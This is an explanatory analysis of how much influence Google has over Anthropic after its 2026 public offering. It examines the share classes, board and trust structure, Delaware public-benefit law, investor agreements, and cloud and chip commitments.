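The board would also become staggered. According to KSL, its members would divide into three groups of similar size (such as two, two and three for a board of seven) and serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Large American companies have mostly moved away from this system and elect all their directors annually.

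Staggered terms slow down a takeover. Suppose an investor bought most of the Class A shares the year after the Class F share ended. If one of the three shareholder-elected directors came up for election each year, the investor would need three annual elections to replace them all, and would still face four directors chosen by the trust. Staggering also protects directors from ordinary shareholders who are dissatisfied, even when they have good reason to be.

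Google still couldn't vote its present shares after the founders had gone, but it might have more allies. Pension funds and other large investors would then hold much of the general vote, and they would often share Google's interest, as a shareholder, in a higher share price. The trust would be the main obstacle to a change that raised profits at the expense of safety. By then, trustees chosen by earlier trustees would have replaced most or all of those in office today.

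### A proposal that Google favours

Suppose Google comes to think Anthropic is losing sales by testing its models for too long. A fund that owns Class A shares proposes that Anthropic spend no more than 30 days on safety tests before releasing a model. Google supports the proposal, but the trust and all seven founders oppose it.

In a general shareholder vote, the founders' company would cast 50.1% of the votes against the proposal. The founders would also vote their own Class A shares, perhaps a fifth of that class, which would add another 10%. If every other Class A shareholder voted in favour, the proposal would lose by about 60% to 40%. Google's 13.4% stake in the company would not count in the vote. If Google sold its whole stake to an investor who agreed with it, the buyer would generally get Class A shares and could vote, but all Class A shares together would still have only 49.9%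 of the votes.

Winning a shareholder vote might not achieve much anyway, because directors run a Delaware company and shareholder proposals about its business are usually only requests. Google would do better to persuade the board to limit testing, but under the formal rules it would lose, because it would have to win over directors who owed their seats to the trust or the founders. The trust could remove and replace any of its directors who sided with Google, and the founders could replace theirs at the next election.

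The outcome could change if either group switched sides. If the founders supported the proposal, it would pass the shareholder vote however the public voted, but four directors chosen by the trust could still refuse to carry it out. If only three such directors were in office, the board might split evenly, and Dario Amodei would then have the deciding vote under the pre-offering rules. If the trust's four directors agreed with Google and the founders didn't, the board could adopt the limit, but it would be relying on managers who thought the limit was dangerous.

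People without votes can also pressure those who have them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's investors had no right to appoint its directors either, but they pressed for his return, and employees revolted. Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

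## What rights do Google's shares carry?

Google's shares entitle it to a little over 13% of anything Anthropic pays out to shareholders, but they carry no vote on ordinary matters and no board seat. Google also has some contractual rights, including the right to advise Anthropic's managers. It can sell its shares, though selling them to punish Anthropic could cost Google billions.

### What court papers showed in 2025

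An antitrust case over Google's search business revealed its stake in Anthropic in March 2025. The Justice Department had proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Gruber (2026) quotes The New York Times as saying that Google had kept such stakes secret "to preserve its competitive edge".

According to the court papers, Google had no votes, board seat or board observer, and could own at most 15% of Anthropic. An observer attends board meetings without voting. That access would matter more for Google than for many investors because Google sells a rival model, and its observer could have heard about unreleased versions of Claude, or safety problems with them, long before the public did. Keeping Google out of board meetings may have protected Anthropic as much as denying Google a vote.

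Google's loans to Anthropic could convert into shares, but the CMA found in 2024 that those shares would also be non-voting.

### Did the 15% cap survive?

The cap on Google's ownership dates from 2023, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. It remained in place after the April 2026 deal, at 14.99%, and a cap of some kind still applied at the public offering. EconoTimes reported that Google would have received fewer shares, and a note for the rest, had its $10 billion purchase taken it past a contractual ownership threshold. Google ended up with 13.4%.

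The cap is weaker than it sounds because Google can waive it, as Zinner found in the October prospectus. Amazon could waive its own 12% cap, and it owned 14.6% after the offering. Neither company seems to have explained how Amazon exceeded 12%, but a waiver is the obvious explanation. Because the investor can waive the cap, it mainly protects the investor, perhaps by keeping its stake below a size that would worry regulators. Anthropic's power to decide whether to issue new shares protects it better against a larger Google stake.

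The cap also applies only to Google's shares. Any funding that would push Google over the limit stays in interest-free notes, so Google could keep financing Anthropic as a lender.

At the offering price, Google could buy about $17 billion of existing shares before it reached 14.99%. If it bought ordinary Class A shares on the stock exchange, and no contract stopped it, those shares would normally carry votes, but only about 1% of the general shareholder vote.

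### What Class N gives Google

Class A and Class N shares have identical rights "except with respect to voting and conversion", according to Anthropic's prospectus. The first $10 billion Google invested in 2026 bought non-voting preferred shares, Zinner reports. Preferred shareholders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company fails or is sold at a low price. Google now holds Class N shares, so it ranks equally with public shareholders.

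Class N shares have no votes "except as otherwise required by law". The main exception in Delaware protects a class of shares from changes aimed at it. If Anthropic wanted to amend its charter to give Class N shares half the dividend of Class A shares, holders of a majority of the Class N shares would have to approve.

Google couldn't decide such a vote alone. Amazon owns more Class N stock than Google, and Nvidia, Microsoft and other suppliers also own some. Google has about 45% of the class, counting only its own stake, Amazon's, and the shares that other suppliers bought in November. Its actual share is probably lower, because some of those suppliers had invested before.

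Google's right to a class vote is narrow. In 2024, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against non-voting shareholders of Fox and Snap who sought a class vote on amendments that shielded company officers from some lawsuits. The court held that the law protects rights peculiar to a class, and every shareholder had the right to sue officers. By that reasoning, Google would probably get no vote on an amendment that changed Anthropic's mission or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because neither is a special right of Class N.

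Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated third party. The buyer gets ordinary voting shares, which makes Google's stake easier to sell. Google can't get votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, because a subsidiary is an affiliate.

### If Google's shares could vote

If Class N shares had one vote each, like Class A shares, and nothing else changed, Google would have about 6.7% of the general vote. The founders' special share would still have 50.1%, and everyone else would divide the remaining 49.9% in proportion to their holdings. Google would get 13.4% of that remainder.

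That would not let Google elect any directors. The founders could still fill all three seats decided by general vote, and Google would have no say over the trust's four seats. Amazon and Google together would have about 14%, which would not be enough to elect a director either.

Removing the founders' special share as well would make a bigger difference, giving Google 13.4% of the general vote and Amazon 14.6%, for a total of 28%. Many shareholders don't vote. If owners of 80% of the shares voted, including Amazon and Google, the two companies would cast 35% of the votes and could often decide a close contest for the three seats.

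Google's lack of votes matters less while the founders keep their special share. If that share lapsed, Class N would be the main thing keeping Google and Amazon from voting in elections for three directors.

A single buyer of Google's whole stake would have about 8% of the general vote, slightly more than Google has in the first case. The buyer's shares would carry votes while Amazon's still didn't, so fewer shareholders would share the 49.9%.

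### Rights in the contracts

Investors in private companies often negotiate rights that their shares don't carry. Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and five financing agreements with Google, Amazon Web Services and Broadcom, according to Rijo. These documents are therefore public, except for the parts Anthropic blacked out.

| Right | What it allows an investor to do | What is known about Google |
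|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Advise managers on significant business issues | Google had this right in 2024; the public version omits the list of issues |
| Information | See accounts or plans that the public can't | The investors' rights agreement is public; such rights usually end when a company goes public |
| Registration | Make the company do the paperwork for a public sale of the investor's shares | The investors' rights agreement is public; such rights usually last for some years after an offering |
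| Participation | Buy new shares in later funding rounds | Google had an option to buy at the public offering, and used it |
| Consent | Block certain decisions | The CMA found no such right in the main agreements in 2024 |
| Transfer | (A limit on the investor) | Class N shares generally convert on sale to an outsider; sales soon after an offering usually face restrictions |

The investors' rights agreement probably matters less now than it did when Anthropic was private. In the standard American version, an investor's rights to private information and to buy a portion of each new share issue end when the company lists its shares. Google would then depend mostly on its own financing agreement for any special right to invest. Like every Delaware shareholder, with or without a vote, it can still ask to inspect certain company records, such as board minutes. It needs a proper purpose, such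 as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and wanting to learn a competitor's plans would not qualify.

The consultation right comes from Google's side letter. The CMA's public decision lists three rights under the August 2024 version, but the second and third are fully redacted. Rijo's list of the prospectus exhibits doesn't include the side letter by name, and it isn't clear whether Google's rights under it outlasted the public offering. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights in 2024, so Anthropic's managers would have been hearing from several companies with different interests, and they could ignore Google's advice after listening to it.

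Google's lack of votes would hardly matter if it could block decisions, such as adopting a new safety rule. The CMA found that the 2024 computing, distribution and funding agreements didn't require Google's consent to any course of action in a way that gave it material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy. The public can't fully check this finding, but the CMA could demand the companies' confidential documents.

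Google's current financing agreement dates from 2026, so the CMA's finding doesn't cover it. But the agreement is unlikely to contain a hidden veto, because Anthropic can't redact material terms and would find it very hard to argue that a rival's veto over its decisions was immaterial to shareholders.

The lack of votes also makes Google's stake easier to overlook, because American disclosure rules often depend on voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic's prospectus defines its principal holders and related persons by their voting securities, which leaves Google and Amazon out of the sections meant to show such relationships. The prospectus describes their contracts elsewhere, but a reader who checked only the list of large shareholders could miss two of the largest. Siegler (2026), in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back*, called it "pretty nuts" that so few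 people were discussing how much of Anthropic the big technology companies owned.

An investor with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares normally has to report its holding to regulators. That rule doesn't cover non-voting shares such as Google's Class N stock, so Google could later sell a large part of its holding before outsiders found out from a company's accounts.

### Could Google threaten to sell?

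A large shareholder with no vote can still threaten to sell. Suppose Google told Anthropic's managers that it would sell a fifth of its shares, worth about $29 billion, unless they released a delayed model. If the sale pushed Anthropic's share price down by 10%, the founders' shares would lose about $14 billion in value. Anthropic would lose no cash, because it was paid when it issued the shares. But it would get less for any new shares it sold, and its employees' stock would be worth less.

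A sudden sale would hurt Google too. Its remaining shares would lose about $12 billion in value, nearly as much as the founders', and it would get a lower price for the ones it sold. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, estimated Amazon's and Google's combined gain at roughly $260 billion. Most of that gain is still on paper, so a lower share price would reduce it.

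Google's stake is so large that selling it quickly would be particularly expensive. At the offering price, its shares were worth about 50% more than all the shares Anthropic and its selling shareholders offered to the public in November. Google could sell that much stock over several years, but a gradual sale would give Anthropic little reason to change its plans.

Google also faces legal limits on selling its shares. Large shareholders usually promise the banks running a public offering not to sell for a period, often about six months, and securities law restricts the quick resale of shares bought in a private sale, such as Google's purchase in November. Google's consultation right could prevent a sale even after these restrictions end. If Anthropic told Google in confidence that a model had failed a safety test, insider-trading law would generally bar Google from selling until the news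 was public.

Some evidence suggests Anthropic once feared losing Google as an investor. During the antitrust case, co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups, according to Thurrott. But Brown was talking about the whole relationship, not just the shares, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress the harm while the Justice Department was considering a forced sale. The department later dropped that proposal, according to Data Center Dynamics. Anthropic was also private then, so Google's shares had far fewer possible buyers than they do now.

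A threat to sell would be most believable if Google already wanted to sell, for example because it needed cash for its own data centres or thought Anthropic's shares were overpriced. Selling would then do Google little harm, but Anthropic would also have less reason to give in, since Google would probably sell eventually anyway. Google couldn't use the same threat again after selling.

### Could Google refuse to invest again?

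Google can't withhold its last $10 billion at will. The money depends on revenue targets and other conditions, and Zinner describes no separate right for Google to withhold it because it dislikes a safety decision.

Beyond that commitment, Google can decline to buy more shares. A threat to do so is credible because Google would only be diluted somewhat and miss a possible profit. But the threat isn't very powerful at present, because Google supplied less than a tenth of the money Anthropic raised in November, and other investors could probably replace that money.

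If Google refused to join a funding round, the greater risk to Anthropic might be how other investors interpreted the refusal. Google knows Anthropic's business well, as its investor and supplier, so other investors could take the refusal as a sign that something was wrong. But Google also competes with Anthropic and might be glad to see it short of money, so they would have to consider that explanation too.

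## Who can enforce Anthropic's mission, and who can undo its protections?

Only shareholders with enough stock can sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its mission. Google owns far more than the required amount, while Claude's users and the wider public have no such right. Google has much less say over the future of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders and employees can apparently override the trust by acting together, and Google's shares probably don't count in that decision.

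### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose, but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A board could delay one model for safety and rush out the next for revenue, and both decisions could be lawful.

Courts will rarely second-guess the directors' decision. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a sensible person could approve. Suppose Anthropic's directors read test results showing that a new model sometimes gives dangerous advice about chemistry, and they delay its release by three months despite being told that this would cost $2 billion. A shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would almost certainly lose, as would one who sued if the directors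 had read the same information and released the model anyway.

A lawsuit would be more likely to succeed if the directors had approved the release without asking for the test results, or if one of them had been taking consulting fees from a company that stood to gain.

Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest in these decisions. Dario Amodei can vote on a costly delay and keep the law's protection, even though the delay might reduce the value of his own shares. Directors also run little risk of paying damages. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong hasn't acted in bad faith under the rules on personal liability. A shareholder who won would more likely get a court order stopping the decision than a large sum of money.

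Directors of ordinary companies also have wide protection, and could often defend a safety delay as good for shareholders in the long run. A PBC's directors can also defend a delay that they admit will permanently cost shareholders money. The law therefore helps a board put safety first if it wants to, but does little to compel it. Anthropic acknowledged this weakness when it introduced the trust, explaining that PBC status does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

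A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The directors choose the standards for measuring this, and the law doesn't require an outside auditor.

### Who may sue

Shareholders can sue over the balance of interests only if they own, alone or as a group, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

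Anthropic's public offering therefore made such lawsuits much easier to bring. Two percent of the company would be about 260 million shares, worth more than $21 billion at the offering price and more than any co-founder's Class A holding. Meeting the $2 million threshold takes only about 24,100 shares.

The law counts all outstanding shares, including those without votes, so Google's Class N shares qualify. Google's stake is worth about 75,000 times the minimum. Google would also have qualified before the offering, because it owned far more than 2%.

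Google could use this right to argue that directors had given too little weight to shareholders' returns. The court would apply the same standard as for any other plaintiff, which is lenient toward directors, and Anthropic's lawyers would point out that Google sells a competing model. Google might also have to hand over its internal messages about Anthropic. A lawsuit over a single delayed model would probably be a poor use of Google's influence.

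The same rule could help people who want Anthropic to be more careful. A charity or a group of worried employees with $2 million of shares could sue directors who had ignored a failed safety test. Before the offering, they would have needed 2% of the company.

The trust probably couldn't bring such a case on its own. It owns one Class T share, which has no claim on profits and no market price, so it falls short of both thresholds. It could join other shareholders in bringing a case, but replacing the directors it elected would be quicker.

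Claude's users and the general public have no right to sue over the mission, even though it is meant to benefit them. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the company's public benefit. Someone harmed by Claude might sue for that harm under other laws, and regulators can pursue a company that lies about its safety practices, but neither could ask a court to make Anthropic's directors properly balance the mission against other interests.

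State attorneys general have a larger role in OpenAI's governance because they supervise charities, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company, which is also a PBC. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum with California's attorney general that preserves the foundation's power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. No charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general has no similar way to intervene.

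### Could Anthropic stop being a PBC?

A PBC can become an ordinary company. Until 2020, Delaware required the approval of two-thirds of the voting shares. Now the board has to propose the change and a majority of the outstanding votes has to approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

Anthropic's founders could supply that majority alone with their Class F share, but they couldn't make the board propose the change. With all four of the trust's seats filled, its directors could refuse to propose it. Those directors couldn't make the change without the founders either.

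A merger normally requires the same two approvals, so Google would need to persuade both the board and the founders to let it buy Anthropic. Google's present shares would give it no vote. loops found that the charter in force in early October required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain events, including a transfer of a majority of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model. This notice would give the trustees time to ask their directors to stop the deal.

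These protections depend on the trust keeping its power over the board. Anyone who could take that power away could remove the main obstacle to the other changes.

### The 2023 failsafe

When Anthropic created the trust, it also created a way to change it against the trustees' wishes. A 2023 account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance sets out three procedures for amending the trust:

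- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the board could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the directors.
- A supermajority of shareholders, meaning some proportion well above half, could make a change without the trustees.

Under those terms, the second procedure has expired, because the trust gained the right to elect a majority in February 2026. The third procedure, the failsafe, was meant to protect investors from trustees who misused their position.

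It is reasonable for investors to have some power to remove the trust. Without it, they would have no remedy short of a lawsuit if the trustees became corrupt or began to pick incompetent directors. But the trust exists partly so that trustees can make decisions investors dislike. If investors can remove it easily, the trustees can only make decisions that investors will tolerate.

The size of the supermajority is therefore crucial. The Harvard account said it would increase as people gained experience with the trust and Anthropic's technology became more powerful, but gave no percentages.

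### Was the trust powerless?

In May 2024 a forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that outsiders had no good reason to believe the trust had power. Anthropic had said publicly that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large. Amazon and Google had both bought big stakes by then, so if their shares counted toward those majorities, a few companies together might have been able to remove the trust.

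The author didn't claim to know that this was true, but objected to the secrecy. A footnote to the 2024 post explained that the trust agreement's wording mattered more than that of most company policies because the agreement was a legal document setting out people's powers over one another. A company can summarise a policy fairly in a blog post, but a summary of a voting rule is almost useless if it omits the percentage required and whose votes count.

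Later evidence suggests that the specific fear about Google was wrong. According to an entry in the Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site, shareholders could meet the threshold in either of two ways before November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred shares and the Class T stock. The other required majorities among the founders' shares and the preferred shares. The entry relies on an AI model's check of the source document, so it deserves some caution. But it is consistent with court papers, which showed in 2025 that Google's shares had no votes. If the entry is right, Google couldn't have helped reach the 75%, however large its stake.

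The 75% threshold applied only until November 2025 and was supposed to rise, so it isn't a reliable guide to today's rule. If a similar rule applied now, outside investors would find it hard to remove the trust. The founders have about 60% of the general vote, so the other shareholders couldn't reach 75% even if they all agreed. If the rule ignored the special share and counted only Class A, the founders would have about a fifth of the votes, and roughly 94% of the remaining votes would have to favor removal.

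The founders couldn't reach 75% alone either. They would need another 15 percentage points, or more than a third of the votes they didn't have.

The founders might not lose much power in such a vote by giving away shares. Rijo found two agreements among the October exhibits that permanently let Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, vote the Anthropic shares of two charities. If a founder donated shares to a charity with an agreement like that, Amodei would get to vote them.

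In the September 2026 version of Anthropic's charter, loops found no provision that would let shareholders override the trust. The charter did allow the trust's Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

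Shareholders might still be able to get around the charter if the trust agreement lets a group of them replace the trustees. The group could install trustees who favoured converting the Class T stock, and those trustees could then give the consent that the charter requires.

Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus on October 26, 2026, less than three weeks after loops had called for the trust agreement's release. The filing met the 2024 post's main demand, but early readings of it suggest that the trust's protections can still be undone.

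### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would do so through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters.

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the employees' Class E stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI, which read the October filing, says Class E stock carries votes on "specified protections". Together these descriptions also suggest that the founders can't remove some of Anthropic's safeguards alone, and that employees decide when the founders and the trust disagree.

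That is an inference from brief descriptions, but it is more plausible than the alternatives. If the founders could override the trust on their own, Anthropic would have had little reason to create a class of employee shares with votes on the protections. If nobody could override it, the failsafe that Anthropic promised investors in 2023 would have disappeared. Stokel-Walker also found that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties, which would be an odd way to describe a change the seven founders could make alone.

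This is consistent with loops's reading, even though the charter loops examined required the trust's consent. That charter predated the public offering, and loops expected Anthropic to replace it before the offering closed. The override could also be in the trust agreement, as loops suspected.

The older rules gave investors with voting preferred shares a role in deciding whether to override the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, employees now seem to have taken over much or all of that role. For someone worried about Google, this is an improvement, because employees don't answer to Google and outside investors often share its interest in a higher share price.

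The power to overrule the trust does not appear to extend to individual board decisions. Suppose the trust's four directors vote to withhold a model and the founders disagree. Nothing in these accounts suggests that founders and employees could vote to release it. They could probably change the trust or its powers and eventually get a different board, but that would take time, and a vote among Anthropic's large workforce would be hard to keep out of the news. The trustees and their directors could argue their case in public before the process ended.

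### Are employees good guardians?

Employees have a big advantage over other shareholders because they know what is going on. If the founders wanted to weaken the trust to release a dangerous model, they would have to ask permission from a group that included the people who had built and tested it. A public shareholder might learn of the danger only after the vote.

Employees' interests are less reassuring. Class E shares carry no claim on profits, but many employees own other Anthropic stock that does, so a delay that lowered the share price would cost them money, as it would Google. They also work for the founders, who have considerable influence over their careers, and the trust would need employees' support most when it was in conflict with the founders.

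OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is an awkward precedent because employees sided with Sam Altman against the directors who had dismissed him. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later found the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's staff would have ignored a safety warning, but it does show how quickly employees can rally behind a popular chief executive. In a similar revolt at Anthropic, employees might also have formal votes.

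The employees' vote is therefore probably better at restraining the founders than at protecting the trust from them. It prevents the seven founders from removing the trust quietly, but it wouldn't help much if they and most of the staff shared a mistaken view of a model's safety.

Google can't easily acquire these votes. Rijo found that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor, so a researcher who left to work on Gemini would presumably lose the vote. Google, like anyone else, could still try to persuade Anthropic's employees, many of whom use its chips and deal with its engineers.

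If the founders and employees abolished the trust, the founders would probably gain more than Google. If the four board seats that the trust now fills went to the general shareholder vote, the founders could fill the whole board, and Google would still have no vote. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the loss of the Class T stock, and that directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit. But only shareholders could then hold the directors to those provisions, and they would have to do so under the forgiving legal standard described above.

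### Do Google's shares count?

The table shows whether Google's non-voting Class N shares would count towards each way of undoing Anthropic's protections.

| Change | Who decides | Do Google's Class N shares count? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending PBC status | The board, then the general shareholder vote | No |
| Merging with another company | The board, then usually the general shareholder vote | No |
| Converting the Class T stock under the September 2026 charter | The trust, plus supermajorities of several share classes | Probably not |
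| Changing the trust without its consent, before November 2025 | 75% of voting power, or majorities of founders' and preferred shares | Not towards the 75% |
| Changing the trust without its consent now | Founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | Probably not |

The last answer is less certain than the first two because the trust agreement is a contract. The parties could have agreed to count shares however they liked, including by economic value, even if the shares have no vote under the charter. But that would have given Google and Amazon a say in whether the trust survives, after Anthropic had taken care to deny them votes elsewhere. The older 75% rule left out non-voting preferred shares, and no one has reported that the new agreement counts them.

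Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic. If Class N shares did count, and removing the trust took 75% of all shares with a claim on profits, the two companies could block the removal together, though neither could do so alone. They could also supply more than a third of the votes needed to remove it. If Class N shares don't count, Google can't help remove the trust or help save it, except by selling its shares to someone who could vote them.

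### Who can enforce the trust agreement?

Changing the trust is different from making the trustees obey its rules. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a trustee who breaks the rules, or have a guardian sue for them if they are children. Anthropic's trust serves a purpose rather than particular people, so it has no such beneficiaries, and the agreement has to name someone who can enforce it.

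The 2023 version allowed enforcement by the company and by groups of shareholders who had owned enough of its equity for long enough. The 2024 post raised the concern that this clause might give investors a second way to disable the trust, but said the clause's meaning was unclear. More likely, it only let the company and these shareholders ask a court to make the trustees follow the agreement. For example, they could sue if a trustee secretly bought Anthropic shares, but not just because they would have preferred a different director.

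Google may well belong to the group that can enforce the agreement. It has invested in Anthropic since 2022 and owns more than 13% of it. The clause also referred to equity rather than votes, which suggests non-voting shares could count. If the 2026 agreement kept that wording, Google might have the right to sue the trustees even though it has no part in choosing or removing them.

Anthropic might hesitate to enforce the agreement against the trustees. Its board would normally decide whether to sue, and the trustees elect most of the directors and can dismiss them. Large investors could be the most likely to enforce the agreement, and they would have more reason to act against some breaches than others. They would have a strong motive to complain if trustees used the trust's money or powers to slow Anthropic down in a way the agreement forbade. But if the agreement required trustees to fill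 empty board seats promptly and they left one vacant for six months, the trust could lose its majority in a vote on a dangerous model. An investor who wanted the model released would have no reason to sue over the vacancy.

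## How much leverage does Google have as a supplier and sales channel?

Google has more leverage over Anthropic as a supplier than as a shareholder. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google Cloud by July 2033, and it plans to use many more of Google's chips. If the two companies broke off relations, Anthropic would suffer much more than Google in the first year. Over five years the losses would be more even, because Anthropic could find other suppliers while Google lost a very large customer and part of the value of its stake.

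### What Anthropic buys

Anthropic uses computing power to train new models, experiment on and test them, and answer customers' requests. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If chips ran short, Anthropic could therefore keep Claude running for its customers by taking chips from research. It would then have to divide what was left between safety tests and training new models.

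Anthropic rents TPUs from Google Cloud. Google designed these chips to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the work of running an AI model. Google owns the chips and handles the buildings, electricity and repairs. An expansion in October 2025 gave Anthropic access to up to one million TPUs over the life of the deal, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*.

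On April 6, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a much bigger agreement with Google and Broadcom, for "multiple gigawatts" of computing capacity that would start to become available in 2027. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the figure at five gigawatts. Data-centre companies measure capacity in electrical power because the power supply often limits how many chips they can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

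Amazon has agreed to supply up to five gigawatts too, so Google isn't Anthropic's only supplier on that scale.

### Broadcom's chips and Google's guarantees

Google designs the TPU, and Broadcom turns the design into a chip that a factory can make. Broadcom also leases TPU systems directly to Anthropic. Rijo found $161.2 billion of Broadcom equipment leases in the October prospectus, more than Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google Cloud.

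Under a March 2026 agreement, Broadcom lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its quarterly lease fees with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. Rijo reports that Broadcom adds interest to the debt every quarter, at 9% a year in normal conditions and 13% during the contract's "Breach Period". If Anthropic covered $1 billion of fees this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the normal rate or $1.9 billion at the higher one.

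Other investors have also financed the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, for a company set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt.

These leases weaken Google's hold on Anthropic somewhat, because Google can't close a cloud account to cut off chips that someone else owns. But Google designs each new generation of TPUs, and Broadcom would presumably need its permission to supply them to Anthropic. Google's leverage over leased chips therefore comes mostly from its control over the chips Anthropic will want in a few years.

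Google also guarantees the rent on some data centres that use its chips. Developers usually borrow to build data centres, and lenders worry that a young AI company will stop paying its rent, so Google promises to pay if the tenant doesn't. By July 2026 it had guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments, up from $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). That total covers all such leases, and it isn't clear how much of it concerns Anthropic.

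A guarantee gives Google leverage mainly before Google signs it. If Anthropic needed a new site and no lender would finance it without Google's backing, Google could refuse or ask for something in return. After signing, Google can't easily withdraw a promise that the landlord and lenders rely on. It also has a reason to help the tenant stay solvent, because it would lose money if the tenant failed.

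### The minimum payments

Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google Cloud rose from about $114.5 billion in its first public prospectus to $121.3 billion in the November 2 version, after the companies amended their contract through October. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the amended terms for the three big cloud companies. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has a different kind of contract, which Zinner describes.

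| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | For a similar breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
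| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Google accounts for about 44% of the $276.2 billion that Anthropic has promised the three cloud companies, and 13.5% of Anthropic's total commitments of $895.4 billion.

The smaller percentage understates how much Anthropic will depend on Google's technology because it leaves out the Broadcom leases. The Google minimum and the leases come to about $282 billion, or nearly a third of the total. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects this to cost $125 billion to $150 billion, which its total doesn't include. If it were included, around 40% of Anthropic's planned spending would go on Google's cloud or chips.

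22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, expects an even greater concentration, with Broadcom chips making up over 70% of Anthropic's computing fleet by the end of the decade. Almost all of these would presumably be TPUs. A forecast that far ahead could easily be wrong, but Anthropic's contracts also suggest heavier reliance on these chips.

### If Anthropic uses less than it promised

Anthropic has to pay Google at least the minimum even if it uses less computing. If the minimum for some period were $16 billion and Anthropic used only $13 billion worth, it would owe Google the other $3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. The contract with Amazon works the same way.

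A safety pause would therefore be expensive. If spread evenly over the contract, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google come to about $16.5 billion a year. If a new model behaved so alarmingly in tests that Anthropic stopped all training for six months, the company would still owe Google about $8 billion for that period.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If a rival released a better model during the pause, customers could leave within weeks, while Anthropic's computing bills would continue for years. Anthropic has begun to offer businesses lower prices for multi-year commitments, which would reduce this risk.

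Anthropic's minimum payments make caution more expensive, but the company can still afford a pause for now. According to Sean, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, even before the public offering. That was nearly twice what it had to pay over the following 12 months.

The long contract also limits both companies' bargaining power. Anthropic can't credibly threaten to take its business to Amazon when it would have to pay Google anyway. Google can't use an approaching renewal to pressure Anthropic before 2033. It still has leverage over anything Anthropic wants beyond the existing contract, which is important because Anthropic has been adding capacity every few months.

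### If Google runs short of chips

Google uses TPUs to train and run its own Gemini models and also rents them to other cloud customers. If a factory delivered fewer chips than expected, Google would have to decide whose supply to cut. Putting Gemini first could set Anthropic back by months, even if Google did so for ordinary business reasons.

It isn't publicly known how far the contract restrains Google in a shortage. Anthropic can cancel undelivered blocks of Microsoft's capacity, but no published account describes a similar right against Google. Rijo catalogued 33 exhibits, including Google's financing agreement and a chip lease, but he lists no cloud hosting contract with Google. That contract would probably specify how much notice Google must give of a delay, whether it owes compensation, and whether it may serve its own teams first.

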